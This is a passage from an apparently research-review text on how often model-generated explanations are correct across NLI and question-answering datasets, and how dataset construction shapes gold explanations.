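Sentences are easy to find, but they don't always match the steps of the reasoning. "Windmill dunk is part of basketball, not hockey" makes two claims, and in REVEAL the evidence supported only the claim about basketball. A sentence may also be unclear on its own. REVEAL's software replaces pronouns with names before it searches for evidence, but it left "Brown is a basketball player" unchanged, and the search failed to find Jaylen Brown.

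The percentage of correct steps also depends on how a study divides the text. If one sentence in an eight-sentence explanation is wrong, 87.5% of the steps are correct when each sentence counts as a step, but only 75% are correct when the judges join the sentences in pairs. The verdict on the whole chain is the same either way. Step percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both divided the text in the same way.

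A good compromise for hand-checking is to divide the explanation into sentences, then split any sentence that makes two claims which could be true or false separately. Judges should do this before they give any verdicts, so that nobody splits a sentence just to mark part of it correct.

### Errors that the model corrects itself

Current models often write out a mistake, then correct it and continue correctly. In the football example, a model might write, "Claire is now left midfielder. Wait, Alice was right midfielder, so Claire is right midfielder." If every relevant step has to be correct, this chain fails, even though its final position for Claire is correct. Under REVEAL's rule about faulty inferences, the correction would also get no verdict, because it comes after the mistake.

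The simplest solution is to record both whether the model made any mistake along the way and whether the steps that the final answer still relies on are correct. The first result is useful for studying how often the model makes mistakes, and the second for deciding whether to trust the answer. Judges can mark the mistaken step as "wrong, later corrected" and resume judging from the correction.

A mistake should count as corrected only if the later steps use the new claim. A model may write "wait" and then keep using the old claim. It may also replace a right step with a wrong one, in which case the supposed correction is the first wrong step.

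### Very long reasoning traces

In the puzzle study, wrong answers from one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had 51 steps on average and as many as 179. At REVEAL's pace of five to ten minutes a step, one judge would need 15 to 30 hours to check the longest. Puzzle steps are probably quicker to check than facts about the world, but few studies could have several judges check many traces that long.

A judge who reads a random sample of steps can estimate how many are correct, but learns little about whether the whole chain is correct. If a trace of 179 steps contains one mistake, a judge who reads 20 random steps has an 11% chance of finding it.

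Software can help a judge choose which steps to read. Wen and colleagues slightly altered the numbers that represent the text inside a model and measured how much the probability of each following word changed. They marked steps with large changes as uncertain. In the better version of their method, the most uncertain 20% of steps included the first wrong one in 50% to 59% of faulty chains on mathematics and logic. For longer answers to graduate-level science questions, the figures were 43% and 50% for two newer models. Choosing steps at random would find about 20%. The method is useful for finding some mistakes quickly, but a judge who read only the marked steps would still miss the first error in roughly half of the faulty chains.

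Another option is to start from the final answer and work backwards, checking only the steps it depends on. This skips repetition and abandoned attempts, and can show whether a sound argument supports the answer. But it may miss why the model went wrong. If the model considered the right answer and dropped it because of a mistake, that mistake is in a part of the trace that the final argument doesn't use. When the answer is wrong, the judge should also look for where the model dropped the right one.

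## How correctness differs between datasets

Models sometimes explain simple datasets less well than complex ones. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, got its facts wrong more often on eight-sentence puzzles than on questions about Wikipedia. GPT-4o explained SICK's short, plain sentences less well than MNLI's letters, reports and phone calls. Splitting "complexity" into parts makes these results easier to understand.

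### What makes a dataset complex

Five properties can make explanations harder to get right:

- The number of steps. "Dogs are animals" is enough for some NLI pairs, while most HotpotQA answers take two facts.
- Outside knowledge. HotpotQA's texts contain the facts a model needs, but an NLI explanation often has to add one, such as that holding a stick involves using hands.
- Distractors, meaning text that looks relevant but leads to a wrong answer.
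- Distance from the training data. This depends on the model as well as the dataset, since a kind of text that is new to one model may be familiar to another.
- Ambiguity of the label. On pairs with label variation, a model can give a sensible explanation for a label that counts as wrong.

Datasets whose questions take more reasoning steps also tend to supply more paragraphs per question. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), which examines reasoning errors on question-answering datasets, classes HotpotQA as easy to medium and MuSiQue as hard. HotpotQA questions take two steps and come with 10 paragraphs, while MuSiQue questions take two to four steps and come with 20. Some MuSiQue questions also can't be answered. If a model's explanations are worse on MuSiQue, either the extra steps or the extra paragraphs could be the reason.

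A right answer is weaker evidence of a correct explanation on a multiple-choice dataset. With only a few options, a model can misdescribe a molecule and still pick the right option. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which used models to label the steps in long reasoning, found that a faulty step was more likely to end in a right answer on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, than on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are numbers.

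To keep the criteria as constant as possible, the comparisons below each come from one team that scored several datasets.

### Two-step puzzles and Wikipedia questions

Ye and Durrett tested InstructGPT on 250 examples from each of three datasets. They built one of these themselves, a synthetic set of puzzles about invented people. One puzzle contains these facts, as eight separate sentences in mixed order:

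- Matthew calls Richard, who is a governor.
- Tiffany calls Nicholas, who is a musician.
- Megan supervises Adam, who is a governor.
- Robert supervises Elizabeth, who is a musician.

The question is who calls a governor, and the answer is Matthew. One person calls a governor, another calls a musician, a third supervises a governor and a fourth supervises a musician, so a model can't find the answer from "calls" or "governor" alone. General knowledge doesn't help either, because the names, verbs and professions are random.

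A program can check these explanations because they always have the same form, first giving someone's profession and then who calls or supervises that person. The program splits the explanation in two and counts it as factual if each half exactly matches a sentence in the puzzle. InstructGPT's answer to this puzzle was "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas." The second half is in the puzzle but the first isn't, so the explanation is not factual.

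Ye and Durrett judged the explanations for e-SNLI and adversarial HotpotQA (the harder version mentioned earlier) by hand.

| Dataset | Order | Factual | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic puzzles | Explain-then-predict | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| Synthetic puzzles | Predict-then-explain | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial HotpotQA | Explain-then-predict | 79.6% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial HotpotQA | Predict-then-explain | 69.2% | 82.0% |
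| e-SNLI | Predict-then-explain | Not judged | 98.8% |

Explanations were less often factual for the synthetic puzzles, even though these look simplest. The difference was clear only when the answer came before the explanation, at about 18 points with a margin of error of about 8. When the explanation came first, the difference was 7 points with a margin of about 7.

The symmetry suggests why answering first worked so badly. Suppose a model uses the word "calls" but doesn't identify who is a governor. It will choose between two callers and be right half the time. If it then writes whatever would justify its choice, the explanation will be true exactly when the answer is right. About half the answers would be right, about half the explanations would be factual, and nearly all the explanations would be consistent. InstructGPT's results were close to this, with 54.8% of answers right, 51.6%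 of explanations factual and 95.2% consistent.

HotpotQA offers more clues than the synthetic puzzles, where all the wrong chains are as natural as the right one. One HotpotQA question asks for the birth year of the journalist who established the Australian Associated Press. The text says Keith Murdoch founded it and was born in 1885. The distractors are near-copies of Murdoch's biography with the details changed, such as one about Luigi Arthur Pirandello, "an John journalist". The odd wording reveals that this is a distractor, and a model may also remember Murdoch from its training.

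To make the HotpotQA test more challenging, Ye and Durrett ran the model on 1,000 questions, then drew 125 that it had answered correctly and 125 that it had got wrong. A natural mix of questions might have produced fewer errors. Ye and Durrett also shortened the texts to two relevant paragraphs and two distractors, and kept only the sentences that mattered, so the full texts might have produced more errors. Because of these choices, the figures don't estimate how often explanations are factual on the whole dataset.

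### When a factual explanation signals a right answer

Ye and Durrett also report how often factuality and accuracy went together, meaning that the explanation was factual and the answer right, or neither was. These percentages, combined with the overall rates, give the number of right answers in each group:

| Dataset and order | Right answers with a factual explanation | Right answers with a nonfactual explanation |
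|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, explain-then-predict | 122 of 182 (67%) | 24 of 68 (35%) |
| Synthetic, predict-then-explain | 120 of 129 (93%) | 17 of 121 (14%) |
| Adversarial HotpotQA, explain-then-predict | 152 of 199 (76%) | 3 of 51 (6%) |
| Adversarial HotpotQA, predict-then-explain | 126 of 173 (73%) | 9 of 77 (12%) |

On HotpotQA, a nonfactual explanation was a strong sign of a wrong answer. A factual explanation was a weaker sign of a right one, since about a quarter of the answers with factual explanations were wrong. A model can state two true facts that don't answer the question. This was clearest with OPT, a language model from Meta. When it explained before answering on the synthetic puzzles, 77.2% of its explanations were factual but only 30% of its answers were right.

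Ye and Durrett used the link between factuality and accuracy to correct answers on the synthetic set. They went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers in order and chose the first one with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. It worked well because the model gave its answer before its explanation, so a nonfactual explanation usually meant a wrong answer, and because a program could check every statement. On HotpotQA, someone would have to read the explanations or rely on a rougher automatic score.

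On e-SNLI, nearly all the explanations supported the model's label, but only 62% of the labels were right. Consistency between explanation and label therefore hardly helps a reader decide whether to trust a label on this dataset. A judge who scored only consistency would rate e-SNLI the best explained of the three datasets, although the model was wrong about as often on it as on the other two.

### From photo captions to other kinds of text

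Kumar and Talukdar tested how well systems explain text unlike their training data. They trained NILE and the rebuilt baseline on SNLI captions, then had people judge explanations for the first 100 pairs of MNLI's development set. The table shows these results alongside some of the earlier SNLI results. "Correct" is the average number of explanations that a judge accepted among correctly labeled pairs.

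| System | SNLI: right labels | SNLI: correct | SNLI: share | MNLI: right labels | MNLI: correct | MNLI: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt baseline | 77 | 71.2 | 92.47% | 48 | 22.67 | 47.22% |
| NILE:post-hoc | 90 | 81.4 | 90.44% | 69 | 47.67 | 69.08% |
| NILE-PH (Independent) | 78 | 72.0 | 92.31% | 46 | 34.33 | 74.64% |
| NILE (Independent) | 91 | 82.4 | 90.55% | 64 | 45.67 | 71.35% |

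The other versions of NILE also fell, from about 91% on SNLI to between 71% and 75% on MNLI. These shares exclude pairs that the model labeled wrongly, which were much more common on MNLI. Out of all 100 pairs, the baseline's correct explanations dropped from about 71 to 23. The baseline labeled only 48 MNLI pairs correctly, so the 95% interval for its MNLI share is wide, roughly 34% to 61%, but still far below its SNLI result.

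The baseline and NILE-PH got almost the same number of labels right on each dataset, yet NILE-PH gave about 12 more correct explanations on MNLI, probably because the two systems choose labels differently. Kumar and Talukdar point out that e-SNLI explanations for different labels have different forms, so the baseline can pick the label from the form of its explanation alone. On unfamiliar text, it might write a sentence that sounds like a typical explanation of a contradiction and get the right label even if the explanation is wrong. NILE-PH writes an explanation for every label, each in the usual form, so it has to choose between them by content.

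The drop in correctness from SNLI to MNLI has several possible causes. MNLI was new to both systems, and its texts are more varied and its labels more open to dispute. The judging panels also differed, since only three of the five SNLI judges scored the MNLI explanations. Training the same systems on MNLI explanations could separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, but MNLI has no gold explanations to train on.

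For labels, that comparison is possible. *MorphNLI* reports the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, after training on either SICK or MNLI:

| | Tested on SICK | Tested on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on SICK** | 90.64% | 53.00% |
| **Trained on MNLI** | 56.62% | 89.91% |

Neither dataset was much harder than the other for a model trained on it. Whichever dataset a model was trained on, its score fell by more than 30 points when it was tested on the other. This is good evidence that distance from the training data can matter more than a dataset's apparent difficulty, although the scores measure the correctness of labels, not explanations. "Distance" also includes differences in how the datasets were labelled, which mattered for GPT-4o.

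### Why GPT-4o did worse on SICK

MorphNLI changes the premise into the hypothesis through a series of small edits, labels each edit and combines the labels. The edits and their labels serve as the explanation. Four judges compared these explanations with those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 20 pairs from each dataset. They gave 2 points for a correct explanation, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for a completely wrong one. The table shows the average as a percentage of the maximum.

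| Explanations | SICK | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.50 | 92.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.50 | 56.67 |
| MorphNLI, edits with labels | 70.63 | 70.00 |
| MorphNLI, edits only | 95.63 | 82.50 |

Although SICK's sentences are shorter and plainer, GPT-4o scored 30 points lower on them. In 6 of the 20 SICK pairs, it wrongly assumed that the premise and hypothesis described the same situation. In one pair, the premise is that a dog has its head in a red and green gift bag, and the hypothesis is that a red and brown dog is not digging its nose inside a holiday gift bag. GPT-4o called this a contradiction, but nothing in the text shows that the two sentences describe the same dog.

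*MorphNLI* attributes the mistake to SNLI, where both sentences of a pair are about the same photo. SNLI has been public for about a decade, so GPT-4o probably saw it in training and learned to assume that paired sentences in other datasets also describe the same scene.

That assumption could explain almost all of the gap. If all six explanations scored zero, GPT-4o's average on the other 14 SICK pairs was about 89%, close to its 92.5% on MNLI. Its low SICK score would then reflect a different rule about who the sentences refer to, rather than difficulty with SICK's language or logic.

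*MorphNLI* also suggests that GPT-4o may have already seen MNLI's development set, from which the 20 MNLI pairs came. Other researchers have found that set in the training data of GPT models. A model that had seen the labels would be more likely to choose the right one, and therefore more likely to explain it correctly. But it couldn't have learned the explanations from MNLI, which doesn't contain any.

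With only twenty pairs, the 95% intervals for GPT-4o are wide, roughly 41% to 80% on SICK and 73% to 98% on MNLI. The researchers also drew five pairs from each of four groups, defined by whether RoBERTa got the label right with the edits and without them. RoBERTa without edits was therefore wrong on half the sample, compared with about a tenth of the full datasets. The judges agreed much less on MNLI, with an average kappa of 0.34 against 0.67 on SICK, so GPT-4o's high MNLI score is less certain. But GPT-4o's labels show a similar gap on the full test sets, where 60.38% are right on SICK and 83.58% on MNLI.

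When judges saw the edits without their labels, they could work out the right label more often on SICK, where the two sentences of a pair usually have similar wording, than on MNLI. On the same 40 pairs, SICK therefore looks harder than MNLI for GPT-4o but easier for a system that rewrites one sentence into another.

### Longer texts

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained two openly available models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to give a label and an explanation, then tested them on 19 datasets they hadn't been trained on. The training examples came from either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose explanations GPT-3 wrote. People rated explanations for three of the 19 datasets from 0 to 1, using the same four answers from "yes" to "no" as *e-ViL*.

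| Dataset | Task | Average premise | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | NLI | 10 words | 0.655 |
| VitaminC | Checking claims against Wikipedia | 28 words | 0.621 |
| XSUM Hallucination | Checking summaries against news articles | 361 words | 0.567 |

Ratings fell as the premises grew longer, and Yang and colleagues suggest that very long articles make it difficult to write a good explanation. Long articles contain more details that can mislead a model, but the three datasets also differ in task and subject, so length alone can't account for the drop.

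The ratings cover 1,560 explanations from 13 trained models, all from cases where the model had chosen the right label. This restriction may hide some of the difference between datasets.

Individual ratings were also very noisy. In one SICK pair, the premise is that a man is performing a large jump, the hypothesis is that someone in a blue jacket is jumping onto a tall cement wall, and the gold label is "contradiction". Three models gave the same explanation, "the relevant information about the claim is lacking in the context." Three people rated each copy, and the average ratings were 0.889, 0.778 and 0.222. The two high ratings make little sense, because missing information is a reason for "neutral". Averaging over hundreds of explanations reduces this noise, but the gap of 0.03 between SICK and VitaminC is still too small to rely on, especially as the 13 models explained many of the same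 pairs.

For all 19 datasets, Yang and colleagues used an automatic score that predicts whether people would accept an explanation. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.48, so it is only a rough guide. For the T5 model trained on all of e-SNLI, the average score was 44.4 out of 100 on NLI, 28.9 on fact-checking and 19.6 on summaries, the same order as in the human ratings.

Within NLI, though, shorter premises didn't always mean better scores. The same model scored 49.8 on MPE, whose premises average 48 words, but only 38.6 on HANS, whose premises average 9. MPE's premises are photo captions, like those in e-SNLI, while HANS has artificial sentences designed to expose shortcuts, so the model's familiarity with the type of text may have mattered more than length. The automatic score could also be biased towards captions, because its developers trained it partly on SNLI.

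The training data also affected the ranking of tasks. The T5 model trained on all of e-FEVER scored slightly higher on summaries (22.4) than on NLI (18.5). The datasets whose premises and hypotheses look difficult to a person may therefore not be the ones a particular model explains badly.

### How far the older rates still hold

Most of these percentages come from older models and went out of date quickly. Ye and Durrett also tested text-davinci-002, a successor to InstructGPT, on their synthetic puzzles. When it answered first, 83.2% of its explanations were factual, up from InstructGPT's 51.6%, and when it explained first, 91.6% were, up from 72.8%. InstructGPT's and NILE's rates are not reliable estimates of how often a model from 2026 explains an answer correctly.

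Recent studies that check reasoning by hand don't always provide newer correctness rates. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) had two annotators label 34 responses from each model on logical tasks. The sample was deliberately balanced between right and wrong answers, so it doesn't give an overall rate. For the models that reason at length before answering, the annotators' agreement rose only from a kappa of 0.29 to 0.48 under a revised labelling scheme.

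Ambiguous labels still cause trouble for much newer models. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, used 1,599 MNLI pairs that 100 people had each labelled. They tested how often models chose the most common label:

| Pairs included | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.29% | 75.05% |
| At least 70% of people agreed | 88.28% | 91.21% |
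| At least 80% agreed | 92.39% | 94.46% |
| At least 90% agreed | 98.25% | 100% |

Both models are nearly perfect on the pairs that people agree on. Their accuracy falls by about 25 points when the disputed pairs are included, but many of the answers counted as errors on those pairs are probably defensible readings.

The study's main task was to explain away an apparent contradiction. In one example, the premise is that the National Football League semifinals are set, and the hypothesis is that "they" were unable to disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy people called this a contradiction. A good explanation might be that the organisers had agreed on the dates but had promised to tell their sponsors first.

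Two of the researchers judged 104 such explanations from 13 models and agreed on 79. The published statistics imply that they accepted only 17 of these 79. But the sample included the same number of explanations from very small models as from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the task is unusual because the model has to defend a reading that most people rejected. This is harder than explaining a label that most people would choose.

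An automatic checker, which agreed with the researchers on 65 of those 79 explanations, scored each model separately. It accepted about 62% of GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations, compared with 11% to 16% for the smallest model. More agreement between people makes a label easier to choose but also harder to argue against. For each extra 10 people out of 100 who had called a pair a contradiction, the odds of a successful explanation fell by about 13%. Chan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that pairs with fewer possible readings are harder to reconcile.

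### Separating the parts of complexity

The evidence is best for distance from the training data and for ambiguity. RoBERTa did well on whichever of SICK and MNLI it was trained on and badly on the other, and current models' accuracy on MNLI rises steadily with human agreement. Both results concern labels rather than explanations. Judges would have to score explanations in experiments of the same design to confirm that their correctness follows the same pattern, though the NILE results make this pattern likely for distance.

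The effect of the number of steps is harder to assess. Ye and Durrett's puzzles and HotpotQA questions both take two steps, but their explanations differ a lot in factuality, so the difference must have some other cause. Extra steps could still matter, since errors can add up over a longer chain.

Distractors probably explain part of why the synthetic puzzles are difficult, but those puzzles also remove every clue from general knowledge. The effect of needing outside knowledge is equally hard to isolate. In REVEAL, for example, judges had the least evidence for the questions that needed the most obscure facts.

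The synthetic puzzles could help separate these effects without anyone having to judge them by hand. Researchers could add a third link to each chain while keeping the total number of sentences fixed, or add more wrong chains while keeping the answer two steps away. To test the effect of outside knowledge, they could give judges explanations of the same questions with and without the missing fact in the text. To test the effect of ambiguity, they could draw 100 MNLI pairs from each level of agreement and have the same people judge the explanations without seeing how others had labelled the pairs.

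## How a dataset's construction affects its explanations

Models learn to explain by training on gold explanations, and researchers often score new explanations against them. Both uses depend on the gold explanations being good, but many have gaps or mistakes, often because of how the dataset's creators collected the text.

### How workers wrote the e-SNLI explanations

Camburu and colleagues had 6,325 online workers explain SNLI's labels in two steps. A worker first highlighted the words that mattered for the label, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. The rules for highlighting depended on the label:

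- **Entailment:** at least one word in the premise.
- **Contradiction:** at least one word in each sentence.
- **Neutral:** words in the hypothesis only, so that workers wouldn't confuse it with the premise.

Software in the worker's browser rejected explanations that had fewer than three words or copied either sentence. It also required each explanation to include some words the worker hadn't highlighted, because an explanation has to connect the key words rather than just list them.

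These rules don't suit entailment, where an explanation often needs several arguments. The software required only one highlighted word in the premise, so a worker could submit an explanation with only one argument.

Camburu and colleagues afterwards filtered out explanations that fit uninformative templates, which led to new explanations for 11% of the dataset. The filter's list has more than a dozen templates for entailment and only five for neutral. In the final hand-check, the error rate was 9.62% overall and 19.55% on entailment. Besides the unfinished arguments, they blame pairs whose hypothesis nearly repeats part of the premise, which leaves workers with little to say. For example, the premise "Four people are bandaging a head wound" entails "People are bandaging an injured head", and the gold explanation, "People are bandaging an injured head wound", only adds one word to the hypothesis.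 The filter should have caught this explanation, so it may be one of the replacement explanations.

The overall error rate of 9.62% is probably too low for the whole dataset. The error rates for the three labels average about 12%, and SNLI has roughly equal numbers of each label. The overall rate could be 9.62% only if less than a fifth of the sample were entailment pairs.

### How many gold explanations are logically valid

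Valentino and colleagues sorted gold explanations from three datasets into their five logical classes. For e-SNLI, they used only entailment pairs. The table gives the percentage in each class.

| Class | e-SNLI | WorldTree | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 31.37 | 12.24 | 17.65 |
| Valid, but redundant premises | 31.37 | 26.53 | 7.84 |
| Missing plausible premise | 17.65 | 38.78 | 21.57 |
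| Logical error | 9.80 | 6.12 | 17.65 |
| No discernible argument | 9.80 | 16.33 | 35.29 |
| **All valid explanations** | **62.74** | **38.77** | **25.49** |

Valentino and colleagues write that they drew 100 examples from each dataset, but these percentages fit samples of 51, 49 and 51. For instance, 31.37% is 16 out of 51. Their discussion also gives QASC's share of invalid explanations as 62.74%, which is e-SNLI's share of valid ones. The correct figure, from their table, is 74.51%.

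With about 50 explanations per dataset, the 95% intervals for the share of valid explanations are roughly 49% to 75% for e-SNLI, 26% to 53% for WorldTree and 16% to 39% for QASC. e-SNLI's lead is real, but the gap between WorldTree and QASC could be due to chance.

e-SNLI probably comes first because its arguments are short. Many of its entailment pairs just replace a specific word with a general one, as in "A violin is an instrument", or drop a detail from the premise. In the second case the hypothesis already follows without any explanation, so whatever the worker writes is redundant.

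WorldTree has the fewest logical errors, 3 out of 49. Jansen and colleagues used annotators who had each trained for about 60 hours, rather than crowdworkers, and every explanation went through four rounds of review, including one by a second annotator. Missing premises are still more common in WorldTree than in the other two datasets. An explanation with six facts has more places for a gap than one with a single sentence, and *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* reports that the longest explanations in WorldTree's second version have 16 facts.

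Some of the gaps were also deliberate. Jansen and colleagues wrote for a reader who knows slightly less than a five-year-old, but they didn't explain everything from first principles because that was too laborious. In the forest-fire question, one sentence they class as a first principle is that protecting a living thing is good for its survival and health. A formal proof needs that sentence, even though a child could follow the explanation without it.

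WorldTree's redundant premises are partly deliberate too. Every sentence in an explanation must share a word with the question, the answer or another sentence, so that software can follow the links. Annotators therefore added some sentences, such as "To add means to increase", purely to connect two others. They also added background that the inference doesn't need, such as "Matter is made of molecules" in an explanation of why water turns into vapour. A judge who marks a model down for leaving these sentences out is penalising it for not following the dataset's format.

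### The two-fact limit in QASC

Khot and colleagues gave each worker one science fact and had them search 17 million sentences from the web for a second fact to combine with it. The worker then wrote a question that the two facts answer together. Khot and colleagues allowed exactly two facts because longer chains tend to drift off topic.

This means that a worker couldn't write a missing premise even after noticing the gap. One question asks what can trigger an immune response, and the answer is transplanted organs. The explanation is:

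1. Antigens are found on cancer cells and the cells of transplanted organs.
2. Anything that can trigger an immune response is called an antigen.

Read strictly, the second sentence means that whatever triggers a response is an antigen, but the argument works only if every antigen triggers one. A charitable judge will read "is called" as a definition that holds in both directions. Even then, the facts show only that something on the organ's cells triggers the response. To conclude that the organ triggers it, we also need the premise that an organ triggers whatever the antigens on its cells trigger. Most readers would supply this premise without noticing, but there was no room for it in the explanation.

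Khot and colleagues tested the questions more thoroughly than the explanations. Five workers answered each question, and the researchers set it aside if at least two workers got it wrong or found it unanswerable. People can answer correctly from general knowledge without seeing the two facts. When Khot and colleagues examined 50 finished questions, 7 needed only one fact and 4 used neither of the two stored with them. This is consistent with Valentino and colleagues' finding that many QASC explanations contain no argument.

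### Wrong options that are also right

Valentino and colleagues found that 49.02% of the QASC sample and 26.53% of the WorldTree sample had more than one plausible answer and an explanation that didn't rule out the others.

In QASC, the cause is probably how Khot and colleagues chose the wrong options. They took right answers from other questions and kept those that best fooled two language models, but an option that fools a model is sometimes a valid answer. For the development and test sets, three people per question then looked for valid answers among the candidate wrong options, and Khot and colleagues removed any that at least one person accepted. They did not do this for the training set, which contains more than 80% of QASC's questions.

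In a question about what plants require for reproduction, the stored answer is "animals", and the options counted as wrong include "energy", "nutrients", "sunlight" and "hormones". A model that picks "energy" could give a true and sensible explanation and still be marked wrong. The stored answer can also be false, as with the claim that chordates are vertebrates. Vertebrates are only one group of chordates, so no valid argument from true facts could lead to that answer.

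ECQA avoids part of this problem because each explanation combines sentences collected about every option. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) tested how much human explanations help a model choose the answer by training a small language model, T5, with and without gold explanations in its input. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 98.9% with ECQA's explanations and from 69.5% to 87.8% with those from an early version of CoS-E, which earlier studies had criticised as poor.

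A model that Yao and colleagues had trained without explanations did worse when given CoS-E explanations and better when given ECQA explanations. Flawed explanations can still be useful for training. But measuring how much explanations help a model can't replace checking them by hand, because an explanation that simply names the answer would help a great deal.

### Why two checks of e-SNLI disagree

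Camburu and colleagues found an error rate of 9.62% in e-SNLI, while Valentino and colleagues found 37.25% of its explanations invalid. The second figure covers only entailment, so it should be compared with Camburu and colleagues' entailment error rate of 19.55%. The remaining difference comes mostly from the criteria used to judge the explanations.

Valentino and colleagues count an explanation as invalid if it omits any premise, even an obvious one. Nine of their 51 explanations failed for this reason alone. If those nine had passed, 10 of 51 would be invalid, or 19.6%, almost exactly the rate Camburu and colleagues found.

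The match is partly coincidental, because the two checks also treat restatements and unfinished arguments differently. Anyone who quotes either figure as "the quality of e-SNLI" should also say what the judges were looking for. Someone choosing training data for a model that explains things to people will probably care more about the e-SNLI rule, while someone building a theorem prover will probably care more about validity.

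### What a model can learn from the hypothesis alone

SNLI's hypotheses contain clues to their labels, which may come partly from the instructions to the workers who wrote them. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", Bowman and colleagues gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true hypothesis. The words "animal" and "outdoors" are typical of entailment hypotheses in SNLI. Workers may have copied the example's method of replacing specific words with general ones.

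Such clues help much less with explanations than with labels. The two networks that Camburu and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone got 66 of 100 labels right but earned only 6.83 out of 100 points for explanations, which were graded with partial credit. Camburu and colleagues conclude that relying on such clues is about ten times harder for explanations than for labels.

Part of that gap exists for any model, because guessing gets a third of the labels right but produces almost no correct explanations. The predict-then-explain model, which read both sentences, got 80 labels right, and its explanations for those pairs earned about 28 points. The networks that saw only the hypothesis reached 83% of its label score but 25% of its explanation score, a gap that is smaller than ten to one but still large.

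The experiment shows that the clues in SNLI's hypotheses weren't enough for this kind of network to explain the labels correctly, but it doesn't show that a model that gives a correct explanation chose its label for that reason.

A correct explanation also doesn't prove that the model used the premise, since the networks in the experiment produced some correct explanations without it. Neutral pairs are the most likely source of these. If a hypothesis mentions a mother, "not every woman is a mother" is a good guess whatever the premise is. The networks date from 2018, and a current model might guess better. Repeating the experiment with one would show how far the result still holds.

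### One scene or two

Bowman and colleagues knew that SNLI's assumption of a single scene has odd results. If every pair of sentences had to be about one event, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Without the assumption, only very general statements could contradict each other. Photo captions were a compromise, because a worker can safely assume that a photo of a dog shows one dog.

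The explanations rarely mention the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. In one example, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction. A worker would naturally explain that a road with a crowd isn't lonely, which is true but omits the assumption that both sentences are about the same road.

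*On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows that a label can depend on the assumption that both sentences refer to the same things. The researchers examined 500 pairs each from SNLI and MNLI and found that this was unclear in about 47% of the SNLI pairs and about 46% of the MNLI pairs. This doesn't conflict with the high agreement that Williams and colleagues reported for MNLI's labels, because people who share the assumption can agree on a label.

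Models trained on these labels make the same assumption about other texts. Chen and colleagues paired claims with sentences from Wikipedia that were mostly about something else. A model trained on SNLI recognised only 22% of the neutral pairs, and only 8% of the contradictions it reported were correct. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was given eight examples instead of SNLI training, recognised 90%, but only 37% of its reported contradictions were correct. The test was deliberately hard, since it included only pairs that another model had labelled as entailment or contradiction. Still, these models made the same kind of error as GPT-4o did on SICK, where it treated two unrelated dogs as one.

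A judge can deal with this by asking whether the explanation would still hold if the sentences described different scenes. If it wouldn't, and the model wasn't instructed to assume one scene, the explanation leaves out an assumption it needs.

### When photos replace the captions

Other researchers built a dataset called SNLI-VE by replacing SNLI's captions with the photos they describe and keeping the old labels. This made many of the neutral labels wrong, because a photo shows details that its caption leaves out. For example, if a caption doesn't mention whether a crowd is outdoors, "the crowd is outdoors" is neutral, but the photo shows whether it is true.

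Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, checked the labels of a random sample of SNLI test pairs against both the text and the photos. Of 171 neutral pairs, about 31% had a label that was right for the caption but wrong for the photo. For entailment and contradiction, the figure was about 1%. Even for the text alone, 16% of the contradiction labels were wrong, compared with 7% for entailment and 2% for neutral. Some of the mislabeled contradiction pairs probably contradict each other only if both sentences describe the same scene.

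*e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same error rate, 30.6%, in its own check of 150 neutral pairs. Paid workers then relabelled the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets. About 62% stayed neutral, 21% became contradictions and 17% became entailments. A new check of 150 pairs found an error rate of 12%, and two thirds of the remaining errors were on ambiguous pairs, such as one that depended on whether a woman in a photo looked sad. The training set kept its old labels, about 55,000 of which would be wrong at a 31% error rate. *e-ViL* later changed 39% of the neutral labels, and removed other doubtful pairs by comparing each hypothesis with all five captions of its photo.

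Do and colleagues also read 100 e-SNLI explanations next to the photos and, counting only pairs with correct labels, found 57% relevant. "Cooking in his apartment is cooking", for example, makes sense for two sentences but doesn't refer to anything in a picture. Explanations that workers wrote for the photos were 83.5% relevant.

Models trained mostly on the old explanations did badly. When the model answered first, 20% of its explanations were relevant, compared with 34.68% correct for similar models on text. When it explained first, 35% were relevant, compared with 49.8% correct on text. The unsuitable training explanations are only part of the reason, because photos are also harder to explain.

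The same problem appears when software generates the images, as in *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), which turned SNLI premises into pictures. One premise has three men on grass "by the water", and the hypothesis puts them by a lake. The premise doesn't specify the kind of water, but an image has to show a lake, a river or the sea. Combining the results from five images per premise didn't bring the expected improvement.

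### Explanations generated from logic

Some researchers avoid faulty gold explanations by generating the whole dataset from logic. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, did this for PrOntoQA. A program builds each question in four steps:

1. It generates a chain of 3 to 10 categories, such as cat, carnivore and mammal, some of them with properties.
2. It picks a starting category, places an individual in it and moves up the chain, with each move forming one step of a proof.
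3. It turns the categories and properties into simple sentences for the model to read, and adds distractors to block shortcuts.
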